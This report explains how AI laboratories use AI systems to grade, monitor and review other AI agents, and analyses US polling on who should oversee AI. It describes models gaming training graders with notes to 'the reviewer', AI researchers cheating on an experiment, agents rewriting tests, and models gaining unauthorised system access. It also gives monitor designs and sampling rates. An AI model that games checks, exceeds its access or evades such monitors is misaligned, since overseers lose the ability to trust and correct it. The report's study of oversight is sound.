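# How the public interprets proposals for AI to oversee AI, and why it matters

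## What does it mean for one AI to oversee another, and why do laboratories propose it?

AI oversight of AI means using one AI system to grade, monitor or audit the behaviour of another, with people reviewing some of the results. The companies that build the most capable systems, including OpenAI and Anthropic, already rely on it in several parts of their work and are experimenting with it in others. The overseer is the person, institution or AI system that does the checking. An AI overseer may be a small classifier that answers only yes or no, or a language model as large as the one it reviews. The human role ranges from approving every step to hearing only about the few cases that an AI has flagged.

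The most immediate reason to have one AI oversee another is the volume of work to check. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, cite reports from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google that AI now writes 75% or more of their new code. They also examined leading open-source AI projects and found more code coming in and fewer human review comments per line. They quote the OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam as saying, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore."

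Some work is also too hard for the available people to judge, however much time they have. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) point out in *Confirmation bias* that people would like AI to help in fields where expert judgement is scarce or unreliable, but they need that same judgement to tell whether the AI is reliable there. Bodkin and colleagues expect the volume of AI output to overwhelm human oversight long before the output becomes too hard for experts to follow.

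A laboratory in this position can slow down to the speed at which people can read, let more work through unread, or hand part of the reading to another AI. The last option looks workable because finding a fault often takes less effort than avoiding one. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) describes tests at OpenAI in which an AI code reviewer caught a large share of known serious faults with a small fraction of the computation used to write the code. But as the reviewer was given less computation, its performance fell faster on AI-written code than on human-written code. The test also covered only faults that people had already found, so it could not show how many faults both people and the reviewer had missed.

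### Grading answers during training

Suppose a shop asks a coding agent, an AI system that writes and runs software with little supervision, to repair a payment program that is failing an automated test. The agent can find and fix the fault, or it can leave the fault in place and rewrite the test so that it passes. An AI overseer can be used while a laboratory trains the agent, while the agent does the job, or while the laboratory works on the agent's successors.

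In this kind of reinforcement training, the agent attempts a task, a grader scores the attempt, and the training process makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. There are far too many attempts for humans to grade, so automated checks, including AI models, score them. The grader judges one attempt at a time, and the agent learns from its scores even when they are wrong. If the grader checks only whether the shop's test now passes, rewriting the test earns full marks and the agent learns to do it. Researchers call this reward hacking. Trębacz and colleagues explain that OpenAI's training-time checkers can use extra information about the task, and that the company sets them to catch as many mistakes as possible, even though this causes false alarms that would lead a working developer to ignore the checkers.

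People see little of the individual grading. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), an automated system at the company reviews every training environment, or exercise a model practises on, before and during training, and a person judges the ones it flags.

Staff can also stop the process. In February 2026 Anthropic rolled back three days of training on a model called Mythos Preview after it began writing notes to "the reviewer" in its code and piling up caveats to collect a reward meant for honesty. In April the company froze changes to its training environments for about a month and flagged more than a tenth of the environments for repair. Human reviewers sometimes wrongly dismissed flags as false alarms, and flawed environments stayed in training longer than they should have.

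### Watching an agent at work

Once the agent is working on the shop's program, an AI monitor can read a log of the commands it runs, the files it changes and, in some systems, the reasoning it writes. The monitor judges whether the agent is staying within what the user asked for, either before an action takes effect or afterwards.

An overseer can check an action before it happens and block it if necessary. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, runs inside a sandbox, a walled-off area of the computer, and in its standard mode it asks the user for permission to reach outside. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer mode in which a second AI agent answers these requests. The paper gives an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions, of which 9,280 stay inside the sandbox and need no approval. The AI reviewer approves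 713 of the other 720 and refuses 7. After 4 of the refusals the agent finds a safer route, and only 3 requests reach the user. So if the repair agent tried to test its fix on live customer records, the reviewer could refuse, the agent could switch to dummy data, and the shop's owner might never hear of it.

Anthropic built a similar gate, auto mode, for its coding agent, Claude Code. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that the checker receives the user's messages and the agent's commands but none of the agent's explanations, so that the agent cannot persuade it with excuses. After three refusals in a row, or twenty in a session, the person decides instead. If nobody is there to ask, the program ends. In August 2026 Anthropic made auto mode the default on its individual and team plans (*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, 2026).

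Other monitors read the log after the AI has acted. OpenAI used one to check tens of millions of internal coding runs in five months. SecurityBrief New Zealand, a technology news site, reported from the company's March 2026 figures that about 1,000 conversations set off moderate-severity alerts, which went to safety and security staff. Many came from employees deliberately testing the system. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document for a model released that September, describes stricter monitoring, which covers every internal run in which the model uses tools and sends alerts that page people who can stop the work. The company has added a parallel system for customers' use of the model.

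An AI reviewer provides one more check by reading the agent's proposed repair before it joins the main program. Trębacz and colleagues reported in December 2025 that every proposed code change inside OpenAI goes through such a review. The change's author decides how to respond to the reviewer's comments, and alters the code after about 53% of them. Codex and its reviewer are the same underlying model with different tasks.

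### Doing safety research on later models

An AI can also work on the methods that shape the next agent. In the shop's case, it would look for a way to train the successor not to rewrite tests. This stretches the word oversight, since the AI is judging research ideas and experimental results rather than watching a particular agent, but laboratories treat it as part of the same plan. In 2023 OpenAI announced that it would build an automated researcher for alignment, the work of making AI systems act as people intend, and use AI systems to help evaluate other AI systems. *OpenAI Launches Superalignment Taskforce*, a commentary that quotes the plan, found little hope for it among people who took the problem seriously, though it noted that this was a biased sample.

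Anthropic has since tried the idea. Its *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) describes an experiment in which nine copies of its model Claude Opus 4.6 worked on how to get a strong model to learn well from a weaker teacher. The teacher stands in for people, and the strong model for systems that surpass them. A score of 0 means the strong model ends up no better than its teacher, and a score of 1 means it reaches its best possible performance. Two human researchers reached 0.23 in seven days. The Claude copies reached 0.97 after five more days, at a cost of about $18,000.

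Anthropic then applied their best method to Claude Sonnet 4 with its production training system and found no statistically significant gain. Some of the AI researchers had also cheated. One skipped the teacher and told the strong model to pick the most common answer. Staff caught and disqualified these entries, and Anthropic concluded that people must keep inspecting the results and the methods.

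In an August 2026 study, Anthropic gave agents built on the newer Opus 4.8 one alignment failure at a time to fix, and used an objective benchmark rather than human judgment to determine whether each fix had worked. The company considers this work comparatively safe to automate for that reason. As a result, though, the people involved see scores and finished experiments, and their main way to stop the process is to decline to use the method. Of the three uses, only this one is still experimental.

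### Scalable and recursive oversight

Much of this work is called scalable oversight, a term that first named a research problem. Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, defined it as the problem of supervising "systems that potentially outperform us on most skills relevant ...". They listed candidate solutions, which researchers now call protocols. In debate, an AI argues both for and against an answer, and a human judge decides. In recursive reward modelling, an AI critic points out flaws to the person who is grading, and people train the critic in the same way.

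Bowman and colleagues let people question an unreliable AI assistant about hard exam questions and long reading passages. People working with the assistant scored about 10 percentage points higher than the assistant alone, and up to 36 points higher than people working without it. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the data and suggested that part of the gain may have come from people answering the factual questions they knew and deferring to the assistant on the rest. That strategy stops helping once the AI knows everything its overseer knows.

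Recursive oversight extends the idea into a chain in which each AI system is checked by another, with people at some point along it. In the version that Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, analyse, a trusted weak model oversees a somewhat stronger one, which then becomes the trusted overseer of a stronger one still. The chain holds only if every link does, so the probabilities multiply:

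p(chain) = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

If each of three links in a chain of overseers holds 90% of the time, the whole chain holds about 73% of the time. Adding links narrows the gap in ability at each step, which makes each step safer, but it also adds places to fail. The best number of links depends on how fast skill at overseeing grows with general ability, compared with skill at evading. Engels and colleagues ran simulated oversight games in which the estimated success rates at one fixed gap in ability ranged from about 9% to 52%.

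Bodkin and colleagues wrote in October 2026 that there is no documented case of leading laboratories using such scalable oversight protocols in production. OpenAI's and Anthropic's accounts of their graders, gates, monitors and code reviewers describe neither debate nor a chain of ever stronger overseers, so the claim holds for those methods. It looks too strong for AI systems used as critics. OpenAI's *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024) presented an AI critic that helps people check AI-written code as a case of scalable oversight. According to Trębacz and colleagues, that research shaped the reviewer that now reads every code change at the company. Trębacz introduced the subject as "scalable oversight in practice" in a talk called *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, which has the same title as the OpenAI post.

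Under the 2022 definition, Bodkin and colleagues could fairly reply that the reviewer handles more code than people can check, not code beyond human understanding. But AI oversight of AI is already in use, and their sentence should not be taken to mean that it is still only a proposal.

### In the loop, or on call

Human oversight means that a person can understand, correct or stop an AI system, but it covers quite different jobs. One is the human in the loop, who must approve each decision before it takes effect. In OpenAI's snapshot, that person would have answered 720 requests. With the AI reviewer, they answer 3 and have no say over the 713 that the reviewer approved.

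People are further removed from an AI's actions when another AI monitors its logs, and they see even less when the monitor reads only a sample. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a rud.is blog post about the company's own document, says that AI monitors of Anthropic's internal traffic read everything in one category of agent work, 25% of the consequential commands from common coding agents, and 5% of another category. People see less than the monitors do, and they can miss a bad action because no monitor read it or because a monitor judged it harmless.

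An alert that arrives late can't undo what an AI agent has already done, although it can still prevent the agent's next step. In July 2026 Anthropic reported three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during tests. Anthropic said it then added an AI classifier to its own evaluations. The classifier blocks a suspected escape and ends the task without waiting for a person to decide, and it alerts a person to what happened.

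People who are asked to approve an AI's actions may not pay attention either. Anthropic found that users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission requests, and suspects that many click by reflex. The company acknowledges that most of the requests were probably harmless, so the approval rate alone is weak evidence of inattention. Users reject 39% of the plans the agent proposes, but a plan gives them much more to disagree with than a single command does. Better evidence comes from a trial in which the AI check stopped far more planted dangerous commands than paid testers did. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

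Bodkin and colleagues argue that a person's approval means nothing if that person does not understand the work. They note that, by Anthropic's own count, Claude "leads" 26% of the company's research and development. On Anthropic's scale, "leads" means that the AI completes most of a task while a person supervises and approves the output, which the person can do without understanding it. Bodkin and colleagues want independent auditors to question the responsible staff, without AI assistance, and to halt development of any contribution the staff cannot explain.

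If a second AI checks the first, a lay reader will probably ask who checks the second. This report discusses the relevant evidence later.

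## What do surveys show about whom the public wants to oversee AI?

Pollsters have often asked Americans who should control AI, but apparently never whether one AI system should check another. A brief search found no such question, which is only weak evidence that none exists. *AI Principles* (2026), a poll for the Future of Life Institute, and the AI Policy Institute's *AI Toplines* (2026) both deal at length with keeping AI under control. Yet in the first 52 questions of the first poll and all 35 of the second, every overseer is a person, a company or a public body.

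Other polls cover related subjects, so any conclusion about AI overseers drawn from them is an inference. The most relevant are about decisions that an AI and a person might share. Polls on human control in general are less relevant because they rarely define what a person must do to be in control. Polls on companies and governments are the least relevant because they cover who should be in charge of the checking, but not whether a person or an AI would do it.

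### When an AI and a person share a decision

The closest survey question is about medical scans. In March 2026, the Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked American adults what they would prefer to rely on if an AI tool had proved more accurate than a human at reading scans. 81% chose AI and a human together, 14% the human alone and 3% the AI alone.

Brian O'Neill, a computer scientist at Quinnipiac, took this as a sign of how little people trust AI. He may be right, but someone who cares only about accuracy could also give this answer. The question compares the AI with a human but doesn't specify how well the two would do together, and if they make different mistakes, each can catch some of the other's. It also doesn't specify who decides when they disagree, which matters a great deal for an overseer. Respondents couldn't choose a second AI in place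 of the human.

In the same survey, 80% said they would be unwilling to take a job in which an AI program was their direct supervisor, assigning their tasks and setting their schedule, while 15% were willing. The AI in this question is an overseer, but it oversees people, and someone who would hate to take orders from software may not mind software that checks other software.

Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* reports on a July 2026 survey in which fewer than one in ten adults said they would let AI decide "without human supervision" who gets a job, a loan, a college place, parole or priority for medical treatment. Depending on the decision, 45% to 54% wanted no AI involvement. Some would accept AI as an assistant, with 34% saying so for hiring and 26% for parole. About three quarters also wanted employers, companies and schools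 to disclose when they use AI to evaluate people or make decisions about them.

Opinion is just as firm on military force. A Morning Consult survey published by the technology think tank ITIF (2026) found that 79% of 1,976 adults said a human should always make the final decision before any use of lethal force.

These answers apply more clearly to some kinds of AI oversight than others. The AI reviewer that approves most requests from OpenAI's coding agent makes final decisions without human supervision. Most people would presumably object if the requests were about parole, but they may be more relaxed about the agent's actual requests, which involve files and network access. A monitor that alerts staff and leaves the decision to them is closer to the assistant's role, which more people accept.

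The phrase "without human supervision" is also ambiguous. A laboratory that uses one AI to check another would probably say that people supervise both systems, because people set the rules and see the alerts. The Rutgers respondents may have had much closer supervision in mind, such as a loan officer reading each application.

### Human control in general

The Future of Life Institute organised a 2023 open letter that called for a pause in training the most powerful AI systems. In its February 2026 poll, it asked likely voters to choose between two statements. 77% chose the one that began "AI must stay under human control", 11% chose the other, and 12% were unsure.

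Anyone who chose that statement accepted at least five claims: that people decide what to delegate to AI, that they understand what it is doing, that they can stop it, that powerful AI has a dependable off switch, and that builders are honest about what their AI can and cannot do. The rival statement also combined several ideas: more independence for AI, opposition to mandatory human oversight, and confidence in "strong engineering, real-world monitoring, and fast fixes".

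It is hard to say which statement fits AI oversight of AI. For instance, OpenAI's monitor for its internal coding agents alerts staff, who have chosen to delegate the checking and can stop the agent, as the human-control statement requires. But they do not understand most of what the agent does, because they never read it. The arrangement is also a form of real-world monitoring, which is part of the less popular statement.

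Two voters could therefore choose human control for very different reasons. One might want an off switch and welcome AI monitors, while another might think a person should read everything an AI does and strongly oppose such monitors. Both would be in the 77%, and no later analysis could distinguish between them.

Some voters may have picked the human-control statement mainly because it ended with a demand for honesty. When the pollsters asked about honesty separately, 83% agreed that AI companies must describe their systems' abilities and limits honestly. The same share agreed that humanity must remain in control of AI and choose whether to delegate decisions to it.

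Many items in *AI Principles* also combine several proposals, even though the survey asks about each principle separately. One item, which 76% agreed with, would forbid AI systems designed to copy themselves, improve themselves autonomously, resist shutdown or control weapons of mass destruction. A voter who fears the weapons but likes the idea of AI doing research on its successors could not express both views. Another item, which drew 85% agreement and about 2% disagreement, would give humans the authority and capacity to "understand, guide, limit, and override" AI systems. This item also combines separate abilities, since people on call can override a system they do not understand.

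The AI Policy Institute's question about an off switch is much simpler. In June 2026, 86% of likely voters agreed that the most powerful AI systems should have a guaranteed "off switch", and 6% disagreed. The institute's report on these results, *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), acknowledges that the question did not specify a mechanism. Either an AI monitor that can shut down another AI or a person who can cut its power would qualify. The institute also found that 82% thought companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can show that they can control it. Respondents could decide for themselves what would count as showing that.

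Campaigners paid for both of these polls, but independent pollsters get similar results. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports on a September survey by the Associated Press and NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago. About eight in ten adults wanted the government to make human control of AI a priority, meaning they called it "extremely" or "very" important (Fortune, *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast*, 2026). About as many said the same about protecting workers, and about half said it about promoting innovation. Because people could call every aim important, the result does not show what they would give up for human control.

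Many people in both parties want humans to control AI. But the pollsters did not ask whether respondents would consider a person to be in control if that person heard only about the cases an AI had flagged.

### Companies, governments and outsiders

Many more polls ask which institution should be responsible. The AI Policy Institute asked likely voters whether AI companies should write their own safety standards and judge their own compliance, or whether the federal government should do both. Respondents preferred the government by 62% to 24%, with majorities among Democrats, Republicans and independents.

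When a company uses its own AI to monitor its other AI systems, the company is still judging itself, however good the software is. Voters who reject company-led standards might reject the monitor for that reason, even if they have no view on whether an AI can do the job.

Independent standards are even more popular. The September Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which shares its title with the March survey, found that 86% of adults would require AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development, and 9% opposed this. The question at least included a tradeoff. According to Claims Journal's *AI Safety Measures Widely Backed by Most Americans, Poll Finds* (2026), 81% also thought safety should come before innovation.

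One reason is that few people trust AI companies. In the September Quinnipiac University Poll, 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, and only 3% had a lot. CBS News (2026) reported in May that 78% of adults thought AI companies and developers were trying to give themselves more power, though 71% also thought they were trying to make scientific and medical advances. According to Futurum Group's *Americans Want AI to Cure Cancer*, Anthropic's own survey of nearly 52,000 Americans found that only 15% trusted AI companies to make key decisions, a result Anthropic had little reason to slant the survey towards.

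People are also more worried about humans misusing AI than about AI acting alone. The September Quinnipiac University Poll found that 52% were more concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity, and 33% about autonomous AI agents harming it. An AI monitor that watches for agents exceeding their instructions mainly addresses the less common concern. It gives little protection against misuse by the managers who decide what the agents and the monitor are for.

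The public distrusts companies but does not have much trust in politicians either. Labow reported that when AP-NORC asked which party would handle AI better, 23% chose the Democrats, 21% chose the Republicans, and 39% said neither could do a good job. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *AI Topline* (2026) found that 65% of adults thought the government had done too little to regulate AI, but only 52% wanted the federal government to take the lead over the states. Balara's *Voters say go slow on AI development* (2025) reported that eight in ten registered voters in a Fox News poll wanted a careful approach, but there was little agreement on who should regulate AI.

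Researchers at RAND, an American policy research institute, compared possible overseers directly. Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle (2026), in *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed*, first asked how important it was for "a responsible entity", such as the US government or a non-profit organisation, to monitor and oversee the most capable AI systems. On a ten-point scale, 78% of adults gave a score of six or more, and 48% gave a ten. The researchers then asked whom people would trust most with such systems, and offered six answers:

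- the US government
- a foreign government
- private firms
- a public-private partnership
- a multinational partnership
- no oversight necessary

The most common answer was "none of the above". Of the respondents who chose an arrangement, more than half picked one of the two partnerships.

The researchers treat "none of the above" as having no opinion, but people who distrust every institution on the list could also choose it, and given the other polls there must be many such people. A more serious problem is that the question asked whom people would trust to "manage and operate" AI systems, which is a different job from checking them. A respondent who wanted private firms to run AI and a government agency to inspect them could have expressed only half of that view.

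Sargent and colleagues also asked how important monitoring was to people, on a ten-point scale. They estimated that each extra point raised the odds of choosing a multinational partnership over "none of the above" by about 23%, and lowered the odds of choosing private firms by about 9%. The estimates adjust for age, sex, income and views on American and Chinese leadership in AI. So the people who care most about monitoring tend not to want companies to do it. Similarly, in a later survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), international bodies were among Americans' top choices to determine how advanced AI develops.

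People may not want a single overseer. Gallup, working with a policy group called SCSP, found majorities in favour of government regulation, independent expert testing and rules that companies agree among themselves. Someone can want all three, but a forced-choice question, which makes respondents pick between two stated positions, can't show this.

An AI overseer does not fit easily into a list of institutions, because some institution has to own it, decide how readily it raises alerts and act on them. A person might welcome an AI monitor run by an independent inspector but object to the same software run by a laboratory. The polls on trust make this plausible, but they do not test it.

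There is less evidence from outside the United States. TechRound reported on a poll by the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, in which 89% of a nationally representative sample supported an independent AI regulator with enforcement powers. This is close to Quinnipiac's American figure for independent standards. But feelings about AI differ considerably between countries. The Pew Research Center (2025) found that as few as 16% of South Koreans were mainly concerned about AI in daily life, and that no more than three in ten adults were mainly excited in any country it surveyed. People in countries where AI causes less worry may not share Americans' views on who should check it.

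### How the wording moves the answers

The AI Policy Institute asked about federal oversight in eight ways, and support ranged from 59% to 78%. Support was lowest for letting government experts test advanced models for national security risks, in a question that also included critics' warning about government influence over private companies. It was highest when voters chose between mandatory safety measures and no regulation of the AI systems.

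Wording may not account for all 19 points, because the eight questions describe different policies and voters may prefer some to others. The institute says it ran split-sample experiments, in which random groups of respondents see different versions of a question. But its published results do not mark any of the eight as going to only part of the sample, so they cannot separate the effect of the wording from the effect of the policy.

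The same survey shows this more clearly in two questions that described a temporary ban on more powerful AI in almost identical words. The ban was chosen by 63% when the alternative was no regulation, but by 21% when the alternative was mandatory guardrails. The most likely explanation is that most people wanted something in between and chose whichever option came closer. Support for a local ban on data centres also fell, from 57% to 38%, when voters could choose data centres with guardrails instead.

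A survey question about AI overseers would be at least as easy to slant. An AI checker sounds prudent if the alternative is that nobody checks the AI's work, but it sounds like a way to save money if the alternative is that a trained person reads every line. An AI laboratory and its critics could each commission an honest poll and get the majority they wanted by offering respondents different alternatives.

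Support also falls when a question mentions a trade-off. *AI Governance*, from the AI policy group Fathom, reports that 83% backed slowing the development of AGI, AI that can match people across most tasks, until its risks are better understood. That question mentioned no trade-off. When Fathom asked about international coordination to manage the slowdown, opinion split almost evenly. Support fell further when the question included the United States giving up some control over its own AI decisions.

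The answers a poll offers also affect its results. In June the AI Policy Institute found 55% in favour of working with other countries on shared safety standards, 26% against and 19% unsure. In May, Fox News (2026) found that 51% of voters wanted to coordinate AI rules with other countries and 49% wanted the US to act independently. Support was about the same in both polls, but opposition was nearly twice as high in the Fox poll. Fox offered independence as an attractive alternative, while the institute offered only "oppose", and almost everyone in the Fox poll took a side. Leaving out "not sure" could create much of the opinion a poll reports on a subject as unfamiliar as AI overseers.

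### Who asked, and how they found people to answer

The main American surveys differ in size and method:

| Survey | Dates | Respondents | How the pollsters found them | Margin of error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sargent and colleagues | March–April 2025 | 2,000 adults | RAND's standing panel | not given |
| *AI Principles* | 19–20 February 2026 | 1,004 likely voters | web panels | ±4.7 |
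| Quinnipiac University Poll, March | 19–23 March 2026 | 1,397 adults | calls to random phone numbers | ±3.3 |
| AI Policy Institute | 10–11 June 2026 | 1,007 likely voters | web panels that people volunteer for | ±4.2 |
| Rutgers University | 5 July–1 August 2026 | 5,154 adults | online, with quotas for age, race and so on | not given |
| Quinnipiac University Poll, September | 24–27 September 2026 | 1,202 adults | calls to random phone numbers | ±3.5 |
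| Labow (AP-NORC) | 24–28 September 2026 | 2,140 adults | panel recruited at random | ±2.9 |

A margin of error measures how much a random sample might differ from the population by chance. It does not account for how people who volunteer for online surveys differ from everyone else, and on a subject like AI those differences could be considerable. The pollsters try to correct for this by giving more weight to underrepresented groups. The AI Policy Institute also had YouGov, an established polling company, repeat some of its questions in 2023, and says the results were similar.

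Several sponsors of these surveys are advocacy groups with a stake in the answers. The Future of Life Institute campaigns for limits on advanced AI, the AI Policy Institute argues for regulating it, and Demand Progress is also an advocacy group. In Demand Progress's *National AI Toplines* (2025), 12% of likely voters trusted technology companies to give safety adequate priority and 70% did not. Quinnipiac's September poll found a similar share, 74%, had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, so Demand Progress's sponsorship does not seem to have distorted this result much.

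Sponsors have more influence over which questions a survey asks and what they include. The AI Policy Institute included arguments from supporters and critics in many of its policy questions, but none in its question about the off switch. It gave that question's result, 86%, the most prominence. The Future of Life Institute did give voters the case against mandatory human oversight, but in a statement that also asked them to accept more independence for AI, which is an unpopular idea.

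### A question that would measure it

A fair question would set AI checking beside the other ways in which a company could deal with more AI-written work than its staff can read:

> Some companies use AI systems to write software. The AI systems can produce more work than the company's staff have time to check. Which of these would you prefer?
>
> - The company uses the AI systems less, so that its staff can check all of the work.
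> - The company's staff check some of the work, and nobody checks the rest.
> - A second AI system checks all of the work, and the company's staff check anything it marks as a possible problem.
> - The company does not use AI systems to write software.
> - Not sure.

The setting is ordinary and specific so that everyone pictures roughly the same thing. If the question were about AI in general, some people would think of chatbots and others of weapons, and the Rutgers results suggest that people's answers depend on the stakes. Writing software is also a job for which laboratories already use AI checkers.

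The question includes a sentence about staff time because most people would otherwise sensibly ask for a person to check everything. That sentence biases the question slightly towards the AI checker, since it gives the main reason for having one. The option to use the AI systems less corrects for this by letting people keep full human checking.

The survey option for an AI checker has to describe what the staff do as well as what the AI does. "A second AI system checks the work" would suggest that no people are involved. "Staff review the results with the help of AI" would sound friendlier but hide that staff don't read most of the work.

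In every option, the checkers report to the same company. If people could choose between a company's AI and a government inspector, their answers could mostly reflect distrust of companies rather than their views on AI checkers. The question also avoids "safety", "independent" and "human control" because people like these terms regardless of what they describe.

It also gives no figure for how accurate the AI checker is, because accuracy depends on the task and the kind of mistake, so any single figure would mislead. Quinnipiac instead asked its respondents to suppose that the AI was proven to be better than a human, which is useful for finding out whether proof would satisfy people.

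People who object to the whole arrangement need a separate answer from "not sure". RAND's "none of the above" may have mixed the two groups. People tend to favour the first option they see on a screen, so the pollster should shuffle the four arrangements for each respondent and keep "not sure" at the end.

Someone whose first choice is for the company to slow down might still tolerate an AI checker, and a follow-up question about which arrangements are unacceptable would reveal this. To separate doubts about AI from doubts about companies, the pollster could show a random half of the sample a version that replaces "the company's staff" with "outside inspectors". With 1,000 people in each half, chance alone could produce a gap of about four percentage points, so only a larger gap would suggest a real difference.

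Pollsters should first ask a few dozen people to explain the question in their own words. Most respondents won't have thought about using AI to check AI, and some will form an opinion on the spot. Knowledge quizzes and deliberative polls can show how easily such answers change. In a deliberative poll, a representative sample answers before and after a balanced briefing and discussion.

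## How well do people understand AI oversight, and do their views change when they learn more?

Many Americans feel they understand AI but do badly on tests of that knowledge. In a July 2026 Rutgers University survey, 59% of adults said they understood the basics of how AI works, up from 50% in late 2024. The same people judged whether 12 statements about AI were accurate and got 48% right on average, where guessing would give about 50%. People may believe false statements about AI as readily as true ones, or some may have skipped statements they were unsure about.

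Daily users were far more confident but hardly more knowledgeable. While 82% said they understood the basics, they averaged 49% on the quiz. Katherine Ognyanova, who coauthored the report, concluded that use seems to raise confidence much faster than knowledge. But the quiz compared different people at one time, so confident people may simply be more willing to use AI. Either way, using a chatbot teaches people very little about AI oversight, because users don't see the graders and monitors.

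People know more about the problem that AI oversight addresses. AP-NORC's *State of the Facts 2026* (2026), a poll from July and August, found that only 20% of American adults think it is easy to verify whether AI-generated information is accurate. Anyone who has tried to check a chatbot's answer on an unfamiliar subject has faced a small version of the difficulty AI laboratories have in checking their systems' work.

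The public also seems to have a reasonable idea of what AI can do. In *The AI expectations gap*, Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026) asked 10,980 American adults and 1,334 Anthropic staff mostly the same questions, and the two groups largely agreed about AI's current abilities. They disagreed about its future, with 91% of staff but 39% of the public expecting AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030. The public's reasonable idea of AI's current abilities is compatible with the poor quiz scores, because a person can know what a chatbot does without knowing how it works, and a group's average can be about right when many of its members are wrong.

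### Does distrust come from ignorance?

A laboratory might hope that people who dislike the idea of AI overseers would accept them if they knew more. This reasoning follows what scholars of science communication call the deficit model, which holds that people distrust a technology because they know too little about it, and that education would remove the distrust. If the model is right, people who know more about AI oversight should trust it more than others do, and people's trust should grow as they learn.

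*Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025) surveyed people in 47 countries and found that those with more AI literacy tended to trust and accept AI more. In emerging economies, where people report more training and understanding, 57% trust AI systems, compared with 39% in advanced economies. Experts are also more positive about AI than the public. Eileen Yam, who directs research on science and society at Pew, discussed this "night and day" gap in an interview with the podcast host Robert Wiblin.

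But the international survey measured literacy by self-report, and the Rutgers quiz suggests that people judge their own knowledge poorly. Gillespie and colleagues also suggest that people in emerging economies may trust AI more because they have more to gain from it. People who are optimistic about AI are more likely to make a career of it, so the experts' optimism may have come before their expertise.

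Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), which the Future of Life Institute published, measured knowledge directly, and its results suggest the opposite. The survey asked 2,000 American adults whether AI could already do each of 16 things and, if not, when it would. The pollsters put the 24% who got at least 12 right in a high-knowledge group and the 15% who got seven or fewer right in a low-knowledge group. They compared what each group saw as good reasons for or against developing "expert-level" AI, which matches skilled people, and "superhuman" AI, which far exceeds them.

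| Share who called this a good reason | High knowledge | Moderate | Low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not to develop superhuman AI: it could become impossible to control | 77% | 66% | 52% |
| Not to develop superhuman AI: it could replace human decision-making | 75% | 65% | 49% |
| Not to develop expert-level AI: it could improve itself without human permission | 69% | 58% | 49% |
| To develop expert-level AI: it could cure diseases | 91% | 83% | 68% |

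The high scorers gave more weight to the main dangers and to many of the benefits. This may partly be because people who know little about AI have fewer opinions about it. But the high scorers also wanted stronger regulation, and their first choice to decide whether and how to develop advanced AI was international scientific organisations, while low scorers chose the technology companies.

People who rated their own knowledge highly had views closer to those of the low scorers. Support for unrestricted development was 39% among low scorers, 39% among daily users of AI and 46% among people who called their knowledge advanced or expert. This may explain why the international survey seemed to support the deficit model. People appear to trust AI more when they feel confident that they understand it, although those with more measured knowledge are more cautious.

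The survey is not decisive, because high scorers were also older, richer and more likely to have a degree, and any of these could affect their views. Worried people may also score higher on the quiz because its correct answers included that AI can already deceive humans and act to prevent its own shutdown. Someone who feared AI but had read nothing about it could get both right. But that person might well lose marks on other questions, such as whether AI can feel genuine emotions or run a successful company, so I doubt this bias explains the whole difference.

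The deficit model also requires someone to decide what counts as knowledge. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, a 2025 survey of AI experts, asked for the top misconception about catastrophic risk from AI. One expert answered that the pressing danger was "evil corporations" rather than evil AI, and another that current methods will not lead to general AI. A quiz could fairly test whether people know what an AI monitor reads, but not whether they are worried enough, because experts disagree about how worried people should be.

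Insiders and the public sometimes reason in similar ways. Sacher and colleagues found that people who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment, and the link was about as strong among Anthropic's staff as among other workers. The two groups seem to start from different expectations but draw similar conclusions from them. If the same is true of views on AI overseers, explaining how the overseers work would change the minds of people who have the facts wrong, but not of people who have the facts right and distrust the company.

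### How people explain AI to themselves

A folk theory is a person's informal belief about how a system works, which guides how they judge it. Researchers usually find them through interviews, because a quiz can show that someone is wrong but not what they believe instead. A brief search found no interviews or focus groups about AI checking AI, though that is weak evidence that none exist. Studies of chatbots do at least show how people fill gaps in their knowledge.

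In interviews for *Banal Deception Human-AI Ecosystems* (2024), several people described ChatGPT as a tool for mining or scraping data from the internet. They gave similar accounts even though they rated their own knowledge very differently. Someone who sees ChatGPT this way might imagine that an AI monitor searches for forbidden words. The monitors that laboratories use on coding agents have the harder task of judging whether an action goes beyond what the user asked for.

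Beginners and experienced users also explain strange chatbot behaviour differently. *How Students (Really) Use ChatGPT* (2025) describes research by Rapp, Di Lodovico and Di Caro on how people react when a chatbot produces nonsense. People with a computer science background or a lot of practice treated the nonsense as an error and carried on. Novices thought the AI had chosen to produce it. They found this uncanny, and it made them more afraid of AI in general.

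These theories affect whom people blame. *The Siren Song of LLMs* (2025), a study of manipulative chatbots, found that people's explanations of the manipulation shaped whether they held the chatbot, its designers or themselves responsible. Some people described the chatbot's motives in human terms even though they knew it was a statistical system. If an AI monitor missed a serious fault, the public might similarly disagree about whether the monitor or the company was responsible.

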